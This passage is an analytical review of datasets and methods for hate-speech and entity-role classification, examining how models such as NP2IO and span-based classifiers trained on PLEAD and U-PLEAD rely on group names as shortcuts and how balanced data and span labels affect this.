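In their example of context, "We should build cell phone towers" makes the towers an Insider. If the writer adds "and show people how it fries their brains", the towers become an Outsider, although their name hasn't changed. A writer can also mark an Outsider without using any negative words. Most readers of "Microchips are telling the government where we are" will understand that the writer sees both the microchips and the government as a threat to privacy.

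Role labels could be especially useful for posts that quote hate to condemn it, which older classifiers often flag. The group would be labelled an Insider and the people who insulted it Outsiders, so the group's label would show that the writer is not attacking it.

Finding the right role can be difficult because the relevant words aren't always next to the name. Rønningstad (2025), in *LTG at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, points out that one sentence can portray several entities differently, and that clues about one entity can be spread over several sentences. Roles may also help to identify the kind of post. *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (2026) argues that conspiracy theories share a recurring structure of roles, such as actor, victim and evidence, as well as recurring topics.

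### The CT5K dataset

Holur and colleagues built their dataset, CT5K, in three steps:

1. They collected public posts from Reddit, YouTube, 4chan and 8kun between March 2020 and June 2021. They kept posts of 150 to 700 characters that contained a word or part of a word such as "vaccine", "pfizer" or "chip".
2. A program picked out the noun phrases in each post.
3. Crowdworkers in the United States read a post with one phrase highlighted and judged whether the writer saw that entity as good, bad or neutral. These answers became the labels Insider, Outsider and neither.

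The result was 5,000 labelled pairs of a post and a phrase, with some posts able to supply several pairs. The crowdworkers were repeatedly reminded to give the writer's view, not their own. The researchers checked a random sample and judged fewer than 10% of the labels wrong, but they don't report how often crowdworkers agreed with each other.

They set aside 500 pairs for testing. Of these, 50.4% had the label Outsider, 31.2% Insider and 18.4% neither.

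### How NP2IO assigns a label

The model, called NP2IO, is a fine-tuned network of the same general kind as BERT. Instead of one verdict for the whole post, it gives a verdict for every token, meaning every word or piece of a word. For token *i*, the network produces a list of numbers Φᵢ that reflects both the token and the rest of the post. A final layer turns this list into three probabilities, one for each label:

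πᵢ = softmax(*W*ᵀΦᵢ + *b*)

*W* and *b* are numbers that the layer learns, and softmax rescales the three results so that they are positive and add up to 1. The loss for a phrase with the correct label *c* is:

*L* = −Σ ln πᵢ(*c*)

The sum includes only the tokens of the labelled phrase, wherever it occurs in the post. Suppose the correct label for "Bill Gates" is Outsider, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.8 at "Bill" and 0.5 at "Gates". The loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or about 0.92. The other words add no terms to the loss, but they affect the probabilities at "Bill" and "Gates", so training can change how the network uses those other words.

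To label a new phrase, NP2IO finds the most probable label for each token and takes a majority vote. If two tokens of a three-token phrase are labelled Outsider and one is labelled neither, the phrase is labelled Outsider.

Two phrases in one post can therefore have different labels, but each phrase has only one label per post, even if the writer uses it in two different roles. *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limitation by labelling each mention separately.

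### When role labels can weaken a shortcut

The arithmetic of the earlier logistic regression also shows why role labels might help. If half of all labels are Outsider, and a particular name is also labelled Outsider half the time, the name doesn't help predict the label, so the model has to use the context.

Some phrases in CT5K come close to this. "Vaccine" and "herd immunity" have no clear majority label. But "I" is usually an Insider, "they" is mostly an Outsider, and "microchip" is always an Outsider. A model can memorise the label of "microchip" as easily as an ordinary classifier can memorise the name of a group that appears only in hateful posts. The search probably contributed, since the researchers were looking for vaccine conspiracy theories and used "chip" as a search term.

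Context-sensitive labels therefore help with an imbalance only if the same name appears in different roles. In a collection of posts that only attack [GROUP], the correct role of [GROUP] would be Outsider in every post, and the shortcut would remain.

### Why transitive labels need a sign

Holur and colleagues illustrate transitivity with two short posts:

- "Bill Gates is developing a vaccine. Vaccines kill people."
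- "Bill Gates is developing a vaccine. Vaccines can eradicate the pandemic."

Both posts contain the same sentence about Bill Gates, which expresses no opinion of him. In the post about killing people, the vaccine is labelled an Outsider, and the label passes to Gates because he is developing it. In the post about ending the pandemic, the vaccine and Gates are both labelled Insiders.

A label does not always pass unchanged from one entity to another. If Gates were blocking the vaccine instead of developing it, a writer who thought vaccines kill people would presumably approve of him. Opposing an Outsider should make someone an Insider, so the rule must keep or reverse the label depending on the kind of link.

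Deng and Wiebe (2014), in *Sentiment Propagation via Implicature Constraints*, had already worked out such a rule for opinions in general. They look at events in which an agent either helps or harms an object. Write *s* = +1 if the writer is positive about something and −1 if the writer is negative, and write *e* = +1 for a helpful event and −1 for a harmful one. Their rules then amount to two steps:

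1. The writer feels the same way about the agent as about the event, so *s*(agent) = *s*(event).
2. The writer approves of helping good things and harming bad things, so *s*(event) = *e* × *s*(object).

Together these give *s*(agent) = *e* × *s*(object).

In the post about vaccines killing people, the object of "kill" is people, whom the writer presumably values (+1). Killing is harmful (−1), so the vaccine gets −1 × +1 = −1. *An Account of Opinion Implicatures* (Wiebe and Deng, 2014), which gives a longer account of the rules, counts creating something as good for it, so "developing" has the sign +1 and Gates gets +1 × −1 = −1. The table also shows the result if "blocking" replaces "developing".

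| What Gates does | What the vaccine does | Vaccine | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develops it | Kills people | −1 | −1 |
| Develops it | Eradicates the pandemic | +1 | +1 |
| Blocks it | Kills people | −1 | +1 |
| Blocks it | Eradicates the pandemic | +1 | −1 |

The signs multiply along a chain. In Deng and Wiebe's example, a reform would "prohibit" insurance companies from "overcharging" patients. Overcharging harms patients (−1) and prohibiting it prevents the harm (−1), so the reform's effect on patients is −1 × −1 = +1. A writer who favours the reform is probably on the patients' side and against the companies.

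The same distinction matters for statements about social groups. "[GROUP] are hiding the gang" and "[GROUP] reported the gang" both mention the group alongside an Outsider, the gang. Only the verb shows whether the writer is condemning or praising the group, so a model that passed on labels without a sign would treat the two sentences alike.

Deng and Wiebe tested their rule on editorials and blogs about the Affordable Care Act, the US health-care reform. People had marked 1,762 events in these texts, recording who did what to whom and whether each event helped or harmed the entity it affected. The program linked entities that took part in the same events into networks. Given the correct label for one entity in a network, it inferred the labels of the others with 89% accuracy. Most networks had only two entities, but accuracy was 90% in those with more.

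The rule needed the sign because 1,070 of the 1,762 events were harmful or prevented something. If the signed rule worked about equally well for both kinds of event, passing every label on unchanged would have been wrong more often than right.

The 89% depends on having hand-marked events and one correct label to start from. When the program had to detect the writer's explicit opinions itself, its accuracy was 54%, no better than calling every entity positive. The rule also has exceptions, since a writer may condemn an action without blaming the person who did it, for instance if it was accidental or forced.

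### Whether NP2IO learned the rule

NP2IO has no rule, signed or unsigned, for passing labels from one phrase to another. Its loss treats each phrase separately, so the label of "vaccine" is never an input when the model labels "Bill Gates". The network would have to infer the connection from the words of the post.

Holur and colleagues show two texts containing the same five phrases, including "Bill Gates" and "the vaccine", which NP2IO labelled differently in each text. A model that used the link between Gates and the vaccine would be expected to change its labels this way. But a model that used only the overall tone of the text could do the same, by labelling both as Outsiders in a gloomy text and as Insiders in a cheerful one. The posts about Gates developing a vaccine have the same weakness as evidence, because Gates and the vaccine always share a label in them.

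The versions with "blocking" would be a better test because Gates and the vaccine need opposite labels in them. The researchers don't report this test or a separate score for phrases whose label depends on another entity. They describe NP2IO as transitive, but their evidence is a few examples and its overall accuracy.

More recent language models may be better at separating a relationship from the tone of the text around it. *Annotation of Positive vs Negative User Interactions for Social Sign Prediction* (2026) found that large language models, given a suitable prompt, can distinguish how two social media users relate to each other from the tone of what they discuss, which earlier methods had struggled to do. For example, two users who get on well may spend a whole conversation complaining about something else. However, the study covers the relationship between two people talking to each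 other, not how a writer portrays the groups in a post.

### Seen and unseen phrases

The main test measured how many of the 500 test phrases NP2IO labelled correctly. Holur and colleagues compared NP2IO with simpler models. One of these, a name-only naive Bayes classifier, uses only the phrase itself and gives it the label it had most often in training. Another uses only the five words on each side of the phrase.

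They also reported results for the 150 test phrases that were not among the labelled training phrases when word endings and common words such as "the" are ignored. Subtracting these results from the totals gives the results for the other 350.

| | All 500 | 350 seen | 150 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP2IO | 65.0% | 63% | 69.3% |
| Name only | 52.0% | 60% | 33.3% |
| Nearby words only | 52.6% | 51% | 55.3% |
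| Always "Outsider" | 50.4% | 47% | 59.3% |

Over all 500 phrases, NP2IO beat the name-only model by 13 percentage points, or 65 phrases. Of those 65, 54 were unseen phrases, where the name-only model guesses at random among three labels and so scores 33.3%. The overall lead is therefore a poor measure of the benefit of using context instead of memorising names.

Of the phrases that had appeared in training, NP2IO labelled 221 correctly and the name-only model 210. Memorising each name's usual label worked almost as well as using the whole post, so the test provides little evidence that NP2IO can override a name's usual label when the context calls for it. This doesn't prove that NP2IO memorised the names, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways.

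Results on the unseen phrases are better evidence that NP2IO uses context, because it can't have memorised labels for them. Always answering "Outsider" would have been right for 59.3% of these phrases. NP2IO beat that baseline by 10 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on the whole test. The 10-point lead amounts to 15 phrases, so its true size is quite uncertain. The model that used only nearby words did worse than the baseline, although Holur and colleagues describe its performance as strong.

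Accuracy is somewhat unfair to NP2IO, because it can reward a program that always answers "Outsider" and never finds an Insider. Averaging F1 over the three labels corrects for this, and NP2IO then scored 0.534 on the whole test, against 0.223 for the constant answer. Its lead was almost as large on unseen phrases, at 0.543 against 0.248, so it had evidently learned something that carried over to new phrases.

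The network may not have learned to rely on context, though. "Government agents" would count as an unseen phrase even if "government" had appeared many times in the labelled data. The network also learned a lot about words during pretraining. The researchers mention that it correctly labelled "depopulation" and "reeducation camps" as Outsiders, and "faith" as an Insider, without having seen them in the labelled data, but many people could guess those labels from the words alone. Measuring how much the rest of the post contributes would require testing the same unseen phrase as both an Insider and an Outsider.

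NP2IO also seems to have been weak at recognising neutral mentions. Its recall averaged over the three labels was only 0.546. Given its overall accuracy and the share of each label, its recall for "neither" was at most about 41%. This weakness is relevant to hate-speech classifiers, where flagging neutral mentions of a group is the classic sign of a shortcut.

Holur and colleagues also tested whether sentiment models could do the task. They trained models on laptop reviews, restaurant reviews and tweets, then tested them on CT5K, treating positive as Insider and negative as Outsider. Average F1 was between 0.35 and 0.42, compared with at least 0.53 when the models were tested on one another's data. The researchers conclude that CT5K requires something models don't learn from ordinary sentiment data. That is plausible, but a model trained on restaurant reviews may also struggle with vaccine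 conspiracy theories because its training data didn't cover the subject.

### Kind words about microchips

The most direct test of memorisation used three words that were nearly always labelled Outsider in training: "microchip", "government" and "chemical". For each word, the researchers wrote five posts that presented it favourably, so the correct label was Insider. They made 20 variants of each post, giving 100 posts per word, and counted how often NP2IO labelled the word correctly.

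| Word | Outsider labels in CT5K | Correctly labelled Insider in the favourable posts |
|---|---|---|
| microchip | 100% | 80% |
| government | 80% | 89% |
| chemical | 100% | 62% |

A model that had only memorised the labels would have scored zero on "microchip" and "chemical". NP2IO did not, which is the best evidence in the study that its labels depend on context.

The test is still very easy. The original posts include "I love microchips", "The government does a good job" and "Chemicals can cure cancer". They are much shorter than the posts in CT5K, and the opinion in each is obvious. According to the study, people often mark Insiders and Outsiders without openly positive or negative language, but the test doesn't cover such cases. None of the 15 original posts requires a transitive label that passes from one named entity to another through a stated link, as in the example of Gates and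 the vaccine.

The 100 posts per word aren't independent, since they come from only five originals. Failing on every variant of one original would lower recall by 20 percentage points, so the 80% score for "microchip" could mean that NP2IO handled four originals perfectly and failed completely on the fifth. The test also has no unfavourable posts of the same length, so a model that labelled everything in short sentences as an Insider would have passed.

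The most informative of the three results is for "chemical", which NP2IO mislabelled 38% of the time even in posts that plainly praised chemicals. Holur and colleagues suspect that pretraining had exposed the network to so much text about harmful chemicals that the context couldn't always outweigh it. If so, better labels would not be enough, because part of the association predates fine-tuning. But "chemical" was also labelled an Outsider every time in the training data, and the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

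None of the three words names a social group. A comparable test for hate speech would put [GROUP] into friendly, neutral and hostile posts and check that the label changed with the post but not with the group. The results for microchips show that such a test is feasible, but not how it would turn out. People's names and group names may have stronger associations from pretraining than "microchip" does, and attacks on groups are often much subtler than the approval in "I love microchips".

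### Names still affect entity-level labels

A larger experiment has since applied something like the missing test to politicians. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, had seven large language models classify whether 450 sentences from news articles portrayed a politician positively, negatively or neutrally. They inserted each of 1,319 politicians' names into every sentence. For example, a sentence about someone who had limited means but helped to solve a conflict should portray that person the same way whoever is named. The researchers left out sentences that a different name would make false or ungrammatical.

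They measured inconsistency by calculating the entropy of each model's answers to a sentence and averaging over all the sentences:

IC = (1/*m*) × Σ *H*(*Yᵢ*)

Here *m* is the number of sentences and *H*(*Yᵢ*) is the entropy of the answers to sentence *i*. Entropy is zero if a model gives the same answer for every name. If the answer is "negative" for half the names and "neutral" for the other half, the entropy is 1, using base-2 logarithms.

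All seven models were inconsistent in all six languages tested. They tended to judge the same sentence more negatively when it named a right-wing or far-right politician, and more positively when it named someone from the left or centre. The effect was stronger in larger models, although they were more accurate overall. The models, which included Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini, are now old, and none had been trained on CT5K or similar data. But the experiment shows that asking a model about an entity's role in a particular sentence doesn't stop it from relying on its associations with the name.

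Replacing the real names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency and slightly improved accuracy in most cases. The invented politicians had the same gender, birth year and country as the real ones, and some inconsistency remained. A hate-speech classifier could use a similar replacement to decide whether the writer attacks someone, but would then need the real name to decide whether the target is a protected group.

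### What became of the approach

CT5K seems to have had little influence, and no later study appears to have used it to train or test a hate-speech classifier. *Parler Games* (Tangherlini, 2024), a talk given in March 2024 by one of CT5K's creators, analysed posts from the social network Parler before the attack on the US Capitol. It listed NP2IO and methods for propagating alignments between actors as things still to be added.

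Some of the same researchers moved from fixed labels to open-ended ones. Holur, Rajesh and colleagues (2024), in *Creating an AI Observer*, trained a language model to write its own description of each actor's role and current state in a news report. A man in a crime report might have the role "suspect" and the state "apprehended". A second model compares the descriptions from successive passages and selects which to keep, so a role can change as the story develops. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) extends this work by defining a role as a set of probabilities for how one actor will act towards others. Calling someone a criminal, for example, raises the probability that they will try to flee from the police. These roles can hold far more detail than Insider and Outsider, but the work aims to follow events in a text, not to keep prejudice out of the labels.

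Other researchers have continued to label entities with a fixed set of roles. Mahmoud and colleagues labelled more than 5,800 mentions of people, organisations and countries in 1,378 news articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine. Their three main roles, protagonist, antagonist and innocent, are divided into 22 finer ones such as "peacemaker", "tyrant" and "scapegoat". A fine-tuned classifier chose the correct main role 75% of the time, and GPT-4o, working only from a prompt, did so about 71% of the time. In English, however, GPT-4o scored higher, at 83% against 69%.

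These scores are encouraging, since the model has to choose among three roles and the annotators agreed only moderately (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). About three quarters of the distinct names occur only once in the labels, so a model can't have memorised many of them from this dataset. But 14 names occur more than 50 times each, and the experiments don't swap one name for another, so they don't show whether the models relied on the article or on existing associations with names such as Vladimir Putin.

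The experiments do show how much context helps. When the fine-tuned classifier learned only the main roles, its accuracy was 72% with the sentence containing the name, 74% with the whole paragraph and 60% with the full article. Adding text can evidently make a role harder to find if most of it concerns someone else. (All of this is context within one text. Earlier messages in a conversation are a separate source of evidence.)

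People may also agree more easily on roles than on how to label a whole post. In *Conspiracy Frame* (Campana Piva, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026), students labelled 2,077 Telegram messages. Their agreement was 0.41 on whether a message contained a conspiracy theory, 0.63 on which words named the in-group and 0.72 on which words named the out-group. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the students marked roles only in messages they had identified as conspiratorial, which were probably the clearer cases.

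All these datasets supply the entity whose role the model has to judge, or mark it in the text. Moderators often don't have this information, because a writer can attack a group without naming it. *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?* (2024) tested whether language models could identify both the target and the writer's attitude towards it. They did worse when the text didn't name the target. Sometimes they chose a target that was nearly the opposite of the correct one, which reversed the attitude too. A model that does this could mistake a post defending [GROUP] for an attack on it.

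### An Outsider is not necessarily dehumanised

NP2IO's labels record whom or what a writer opposes, so even a perfect version would not be a hate-speech classifier. People can oppose a government, a virus or a political party without hating anyone for belonging to a protected group. The crowdworkers' task was even broader, since they judged only whether the writer saw an entity as good, bad or neutral. "I don't trust [GROUP] politicians" and "[GROUP] are rats" would both make their subject an Outsider, but only the second is a dehumanising comparison.

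*Fear and Loathing on the Frontline* (Gerard, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how large the difference is in practice. They studied othering, which means portraying a group as fundamentally different and threatening, and is narrower than opposing something. They divided it into threats to culture or identity, threats to physical safety, vilification, and explicit dehumanisation.

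They compared these categories with existing hate-speech labels on 9,441 posts from Gab. About 87% of the hateful posts contained othering, but only 51% of the posts with othering were hateful, and 37% of the hateful posts contained explicit dehumanisation. People had assigned the hate labels, but a language model assigned the othering labels, so these figures are approximate. Detoxify, a publicly available toxicity classifier, gave posts with explicit dehumanisation an average score of 0.81, compared with 0.42 for posts with only other kinds of othering.

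A platform that removed every post casting a group as an Outsider would remove a lot of speech that annotators don't consider hateful. To recognise dehumanisation, a model also has to identify the words that liken the group to something non-human. Datasets with span labels are meant to help with this.

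## Does labelling the parts of a hateful statement teach a model its structure?

*Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022) labels the parts of each post instead of giving the whole post one label. In its dataset, PLEAD, span labels mark the target, the protected characteristic and the attack. A model learns to find these parts in a new post, and a fixed rule uses their combination to determine whether the post is abusive.

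They argue that moderators have a written policy to apply, while a classifier has only examples. A classifier trained on "Immigrants are parasites" (abusive) and "I love artists" (not abusive) can't tell from those two posts whether "Artists are parasites" is abusive. Adding "I hate immigrants" (abusive) and "I hate artists" (not abusive) can lead it to the right answer, that "Artists are parasites" is not abusive, but only by teaching it that the word "immigrants" makes a post abusive. On this view, training on whole-post labels naturally leads classifiers to rely on group names.

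### From labelled parts to a verdict

Take the post "[GROUP] are parasites", where [GROUP] has a protected characteristic such as religion. An annotator marks [GROUP] twice, as the target and as the protected characteristic, and marks "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The policy forbids dehumanising comparisons that target people for a protected characteristic. All three parts are present, so the post is hateful. Small changes to the post alter the verdict:

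| Post | Protected characteristic | Dehumanising comparison | Negative stance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [GROUP] are parasites | [GROUP] | are parasites | none | Hateful |
| Artists are parasites | none | are parasites | none | Not hateful |
| I live with two [GROUP] | [GROUP] | none | none | Not hateful |
| It's nonsense to say that [GROUP] are parasites | [GROUP] | are parasites | It's nonsense | Not hateful |

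The label "negative stance" marks words that a writer uses to reject a hateful message. The target and the protected characteristic have separate labels because they can be different words. In a post about a friend's little girl who is mixed race, the girl is the target and "is mixed race" is the characteristic.

The full rule for attacks on people is:

hateful = target AND protected characteristic AND (dehumanising comparison OR threat OR derogatory opinion) AND NOT negative stance

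A similar rule covers praise for hateful people, organisations and events. It requires a "hate entity", such as Hitler, and an expression of support.

Under this scheme, a group's name can't trigger a flag unless the model also finds an attack. Harmless posts also become more useful, since a post like "Artists are parasites" can teach a model what a dehumanising comparison looks like.

### What PLEAD contains

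PLEAD has 3,535 English posts from an earlier project in which people wrote sentences to fool a classifier, so most of them are difficult. Three crowdworkers annotated each post, and they often marked different words for the same label. For dehumanising comparisons, the sequence of words shared by two annotations averaged only 51% of the length of the longer one. But two annotators can mark different insults in one post and both be right. An expert who reviewed half of the annotations approved over 90% of them for nearly every label.

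A bigger problem is that PLEAD gives a model few examples of one part without the others, even though it labels each part separately. Of the 919 dehumanising comparisons in the dataset, 883 are in hateful posts. Annotators marked a protected characteristic 2,801 times in hateful posts and only 139 times in harmless ones.

The 2022 model was built on BART, a language model that generates text. It first predicted which labels applied to a post, then filled in the words for each. Its F1 was 75% for deciding whether a post was hateful and 57% for naming the type of hate.

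Calabrese and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier, on the first task five times, changing only the random starting conditions. F1 stayed between 79% and 81%, but accuracy on HateCheck's neutral sentences about groups ranged from 21% to 61%. Models trained on whole-post labels can evidently learn quite different things and still do well on the usual test.

It's less clear that span labels fixed this. The study gives no HateCheck results for the span-based model. The model scored 46% on an adversarial test that alters posts to exploit patterns in the training data, compared with an average of 49% for the five RoBERTa classifiers.

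Some of the model's errors also followed stereotypes. In a post about sexually active couples, it gave "women" as the target, although the word wasn't in the post. In another post, it replaced "foxes" with "apes". It also tended to miss protected characteristics in harmless posts, such as one welcoming refugees. One might expect this, since that label is so rare in harmless training posts.

### Pairing every target with every expression

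By 2025, Calabrese and colleagues suspected that span labels were not enough. People compare Muslims to terrorists and immigrants to parasites more often than they make those comparisons about other groups. A model could therefore learn to recognise "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison only when it appears with certain targets. Recognising familiar parts in new combinations is called compositional generalisation, and it is known to be difficult in other language tasks.

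The researchers built a second dataset, U-PLEAD, to break these associations:

1. They took the labelled spans from PLEAD's training posts and grouped those with similar meanings, such as "burned" and "burn to the ground". They kept 40 protected groups and 20 clusters of each type of expression.
2. A program combined the spans into 384,800 outlines, pairing every target with every expression equally often. For instance, each protected group has 16 simple outlines with each cluster of dehumanising comparisons, which makes 40 × 20 × 16 = 12,800.
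3. An uncensored version of the language model Vicuna wrote a post from each outline, and GPT-3.5 revised it. The researchers dropped the 5% of outlines for which GPT-3.5 failed to include all the required words. This left about 364,000 posts.

The same expressions also appear in harmless posts, which apply them to an unprotected target, give them no clear target, or reject them. So neither "are parasites" nor a group's name is enough on its own to show whether a post is hateful.

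The researchers deliberately included the many implausible pairings that resulted. People would find a pairing odd mainly because they rarely see it, so filtering out odd pairings would bring back the imbalance. Bauer and colleagues had filtered their Dutch identity swaps for plausibility because a swapped sentence may no longer deserve its old label. U-PLEAD avoids that problem in principle, since its verdicts come from the rule rather than from an original post.

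U-PLEAD balances the protected groups against one another, but a classifier trained only on its verdicts could still learn to treat a mention of any of them as a sign of hate. Of the planned posts with a protected target, 60% are hateful (115,200 of 192,000), compared with 5% of the rest (9,600 of 192,800). In the logistic regression from the earlier example, a feature recording whether a post names any protected group would get a weight of about 3.4, close to the 3.6 for the name in that example.

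### Familiar threats in new surroundings

To test whether span labels had taught a model to recognise expressions in any context, the researchers trained Google's Gemma-2-9B to find only threats, because annotators had agreed well on them. One version was trained on PLEAD and another on a similarly sized sample of U-PLEAD. The scores are production F1, which is F1 calculated over individual word labels.

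| Training data | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
| PLEAD | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| U-PLEAD | 73.0 | 76.1 |

The model trained on PLEAD scored 17 points lower on the balanced posts, even though all the threats in them had appeared in its training data. Most of its errors were missed threats. For example, it found "should be shot" in an insulting post about lesbians, but not in a post whose writer reports that some people believe this about Indigenous Australians.

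The model trained on balanced data did almost as well on PLEAD's human-written posts as the model trained on PLEAD itself. Its score may be too low, because PLEAD's annotators marked only one hateful opinion per post, and many of the extra threats the model found were real but unmarked.

That same gap in the annotations makes the 17-point drop harder to interpret. Some U-PLEAD posts contain several attacks, and a model that has learned from PLEAD to mark only one may leave out a threat it could otherwise recognise. Machine-written posts are also clumsier than human ones. The experiment shows convincingly that Gemma's recognition of a threat depended on the surrounding text, but it doesn't isolate the target as the cause. An identity swap would isolate it by changing only the target.

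### When span labels help with balanced data

The researchers then trained Gemma and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the full task, with five possible verdicts: dehumanisation, threat, derogation, support for hate crimes and not hateful. They trained some versions to label spans, then applied the rule to those labels to get a verdict, and trained others to predict only the verdict. When they replaced part of PLEAD with U-PLEAD, they kept the training set the same size.

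When U-PLEAD made up 75% of the training data, the span-based models lost less than 2 points on PLEAD's test posts, while the models trained only on verdicts lost 12. This is good evidence that span labels give a model something useful to learn. Balancing removes many of the clues that connect individual words to a verdict, so a model trained only on verdicts has less to learn from. A span-based model can still learn from a phrase like "should be shot", which has the same span label in every post.

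Real posts remained necessary. With U-PLEAD alone, the span-based models scored nearly 30 points lower on PLEAD and marked far too many spans.

### The eight TARGET tests

To measure performance on new combinations, Calabrese and colleagues created TARGET, a benchmark of 10,593 posts, using the same method as for U-PLEAD. Four of its tests cover attacks on targets, and four parallel tests cover support for hate entities. The new protected targets include pregnant people, veterans, and Taiwanese and Mongolian people.

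The table shows how Gemma's scores changed when U-PLEAD replaced 75% of its PLEAD training data. The verdict scores are micro F1, roughly the percentage of posts given the correct one of five possible verdicts. The last column is production F1.

| What is new to U-PLEAD | Verdict, trained on spans | Verdict, trained on verdicts only | Finding the spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target | 56.3 → 60.1 | 50.6 → 53.4 | 41.0 → 53.4 |
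| 2. Attacking expression | 60.4 → 59.7 | 56.4 → 56.9 | 43.8 → 53.5 |
| 3. Rejection of an attack | 75.8 → 63.2 | 59.4 → 70.6 | 40.9 → 53.6 |
| 4. Target and expression | 55.4 → 57.4 | 50.6 → 52.5 | 39.0 → 49.4 |
| 1b. Hate entity | 20.9 → 30.9 | 24.0 → 32.7 | 10.7 → 33.4 |
| 2b. Expression of support | 55.7 → 59.2 | 55.3 → 44.7 | 26.7 → 51.4 |
| 3b. Rejection of support | 66.8 → 64.4 | 73.4 → 73.4 | 8.3 → 50.0 |
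| 4b. Entity and expression | 21.3 → 26.9 | 24.8 → 28.5 | 11.4 → 25.8 |
| Geometric mean | 46.9 → 50.3 | 46.2 → 49.2 | 23.0 → 45.0 |

Gemma became almost twice as good at finding the spans, but its verdicts improved by only about 3 points. That figure overstates the typical gain because it is the change in a geometric mean, which is especially sensitive to low scores. Gemma improved in both of the tests where its scores had been lowest (1b and 4b). The ordinary average of the eight verdict scores rose from 51.6 to 52.7 with span labels, and from 49.3 to 51.6 without them. The better verdicts therefore seem to come from the balanced data rather than the span labels.

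For new targets, the case closest to an attack on an unfamiliar group, the span-based verdicts improved by about 4 points for Gemma and 2 for Llama (from 53.8 to 56.0). Neither span-based model improved on new attacking expressions. But the expressions in test 2 came from parts of PLEAD that the researchers had left out of U-PLEAD, so models trained on PLEAD may well have encountered them in training. Gemma scored 54.8 when it was trained on U-PLEAD alone, so that the expressions were new to it.

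The large drop in test 3 is a serious drawback. Every post in that test rejects an attack, so every error is a false positive. For the span-based models, these errors rose from about 24% to 37% with Gemma and from 31% to 37% with Llama. Calabrese and colleagues explain that training on U-PLEAD makes a model mark more spans, so it is more likely to complete the conditions for hate. Under the rule, missing a single span such as "It's nonsense" is then enough for the model to label a defence of [GROUP] as an attack. PLEAD contains only 40 examples of the label for such rejections, so the models had few human-written ones to learn from.

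### How far to trust machine-written tests

A domain expert checked 100 posts from each TARGET test. About 94% were fluent and 92% had entirely correct span labels, but only 76% had the correct verdict and 69.5% matched their intended structure. One reason is that GPT-3.5 tried to make hateful posts harmless in 29% of cases. Other posts make little sense, such as one labelled as support for hate crimes that calls a "greeting-master" "definitely ok".

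Calabrese and colleagues argue that the benchmark is good enough because the best model scored only about 50%, well below 76%. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the tests are hard, but a weaker defence of conclusions drawn from differences of 2 or 3 points between training sets. The same language models wrote U-PLEAD and TARGET in the same way, so training on one could make a model familiar with the style and labelling errors of the other. The study has no control group of equally artificial posts with PLEAD's original imbalance, which would have separated the effect of familiarity from the effect of balance, much as Dixon and colleagues' random Wikipedia texts did in their experiment.

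Familiarity probably also explains some of the improvement in finding spans. The earlier threat experiment is better evidence of a real benefit, because in that experiment the model trained on U-PLEAD did well on posts written by people.

The scores of prompted classifiers are harder to interpret. Without fine-tuning, Gemma scored 17 and Llama 10 on TARGET, but they had to choose among five verdicts, which is harder than deciding whether a post is hateful. Both are also small models from 2024, so the results may not apply to today's much stronger ones.

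### Marking the words that justify a label

Other datasets mark which words make a post hateful but don't assign those words different roles. The best known is *HateXplain*, by Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020). They used lists of search words to collect 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and named the communities it targeted. In hateful and offensive posts they also highlighted the words that justified their decision, about 5.5 words per post.

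Training on HateXplain's highlights can teach a model the shortcut it is supposed to prevent. The three most common content words in the hateful highlights are two slurs and an old spelling of "Muslims". In the offensive highlights, "white" is among the top three. PLEAD would also mark these words, but as a target or protected characteristic, which is not enough for a hateful verdict. HateXplain gives them the same label it would give "vermin". Annotators highlighted nothing in normal posts, so the highlights contain no examples of a group's name used harmlessly.

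Training on the highlights can still reduce bias. Models such as BERT give each word an attention weight, which controls how much information the network takes from it. Mathew and colleagues trained BERT to put more attention on the highlighted words. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, pushed this further by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss, *L′*:

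*L* = *L′* + α × (average squared difference between attention and highlights)

The penalty applies only to hateful and offensive posts, and α was 10 in the main experiments.

In the table, "overlap" measures how well a model's most important words match the human highlights. The other columns measure how often the model scores a toxic post above a normal one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They differ in which of the two posts mentions a given community, and each figure combines results for several communities.

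| Model | Overlap | Both mention it | Only the normal post does | Only the toxic post does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.130 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT trained on highlights by Mathew and colleagues | 0.120 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| BERT trained by Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.539 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |

Mathew and colleagues' training made BERT better at telling toxic posts about a community from normal ones, and less likely to mistake a normal mention of the community for toxicity. But the words it relied on matched the highlights no better than before. The words Eilertsen and colleagues' model relied on matched much more closely, but the model was worse than ordinary BERT at separating toxic from normal posts when both mentioned the community. It was better than ordinary BERT at ranking a toxic post that mentioned the community above a normal post that didn't,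 which a model can do partly by reacting to the community's name.

This pattern could arise because the highlighted words include group names, though the study doesn't test that. The comparison is also imperfect because the scores for the first two models come from the earlier study. A model can rely on the same words people highlight and still do poorly at separating hostile from harmless mentions of a group.

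TRuST, the dataset described in *Something Just Like TRuST*, combines texts from five earlier datasets, including HateXplain. Student annotators labelled 11,498 texts for toxicity and target group, and marked the toxic words. In one example from the instructions, a sentence about ignoring the needs of disabled people, only "ignore" is toxic. But some of the most common words in the toxic spans were group names such as "black". A third of the toxic texts had the whole sentence marked, which gives no information about its structure.

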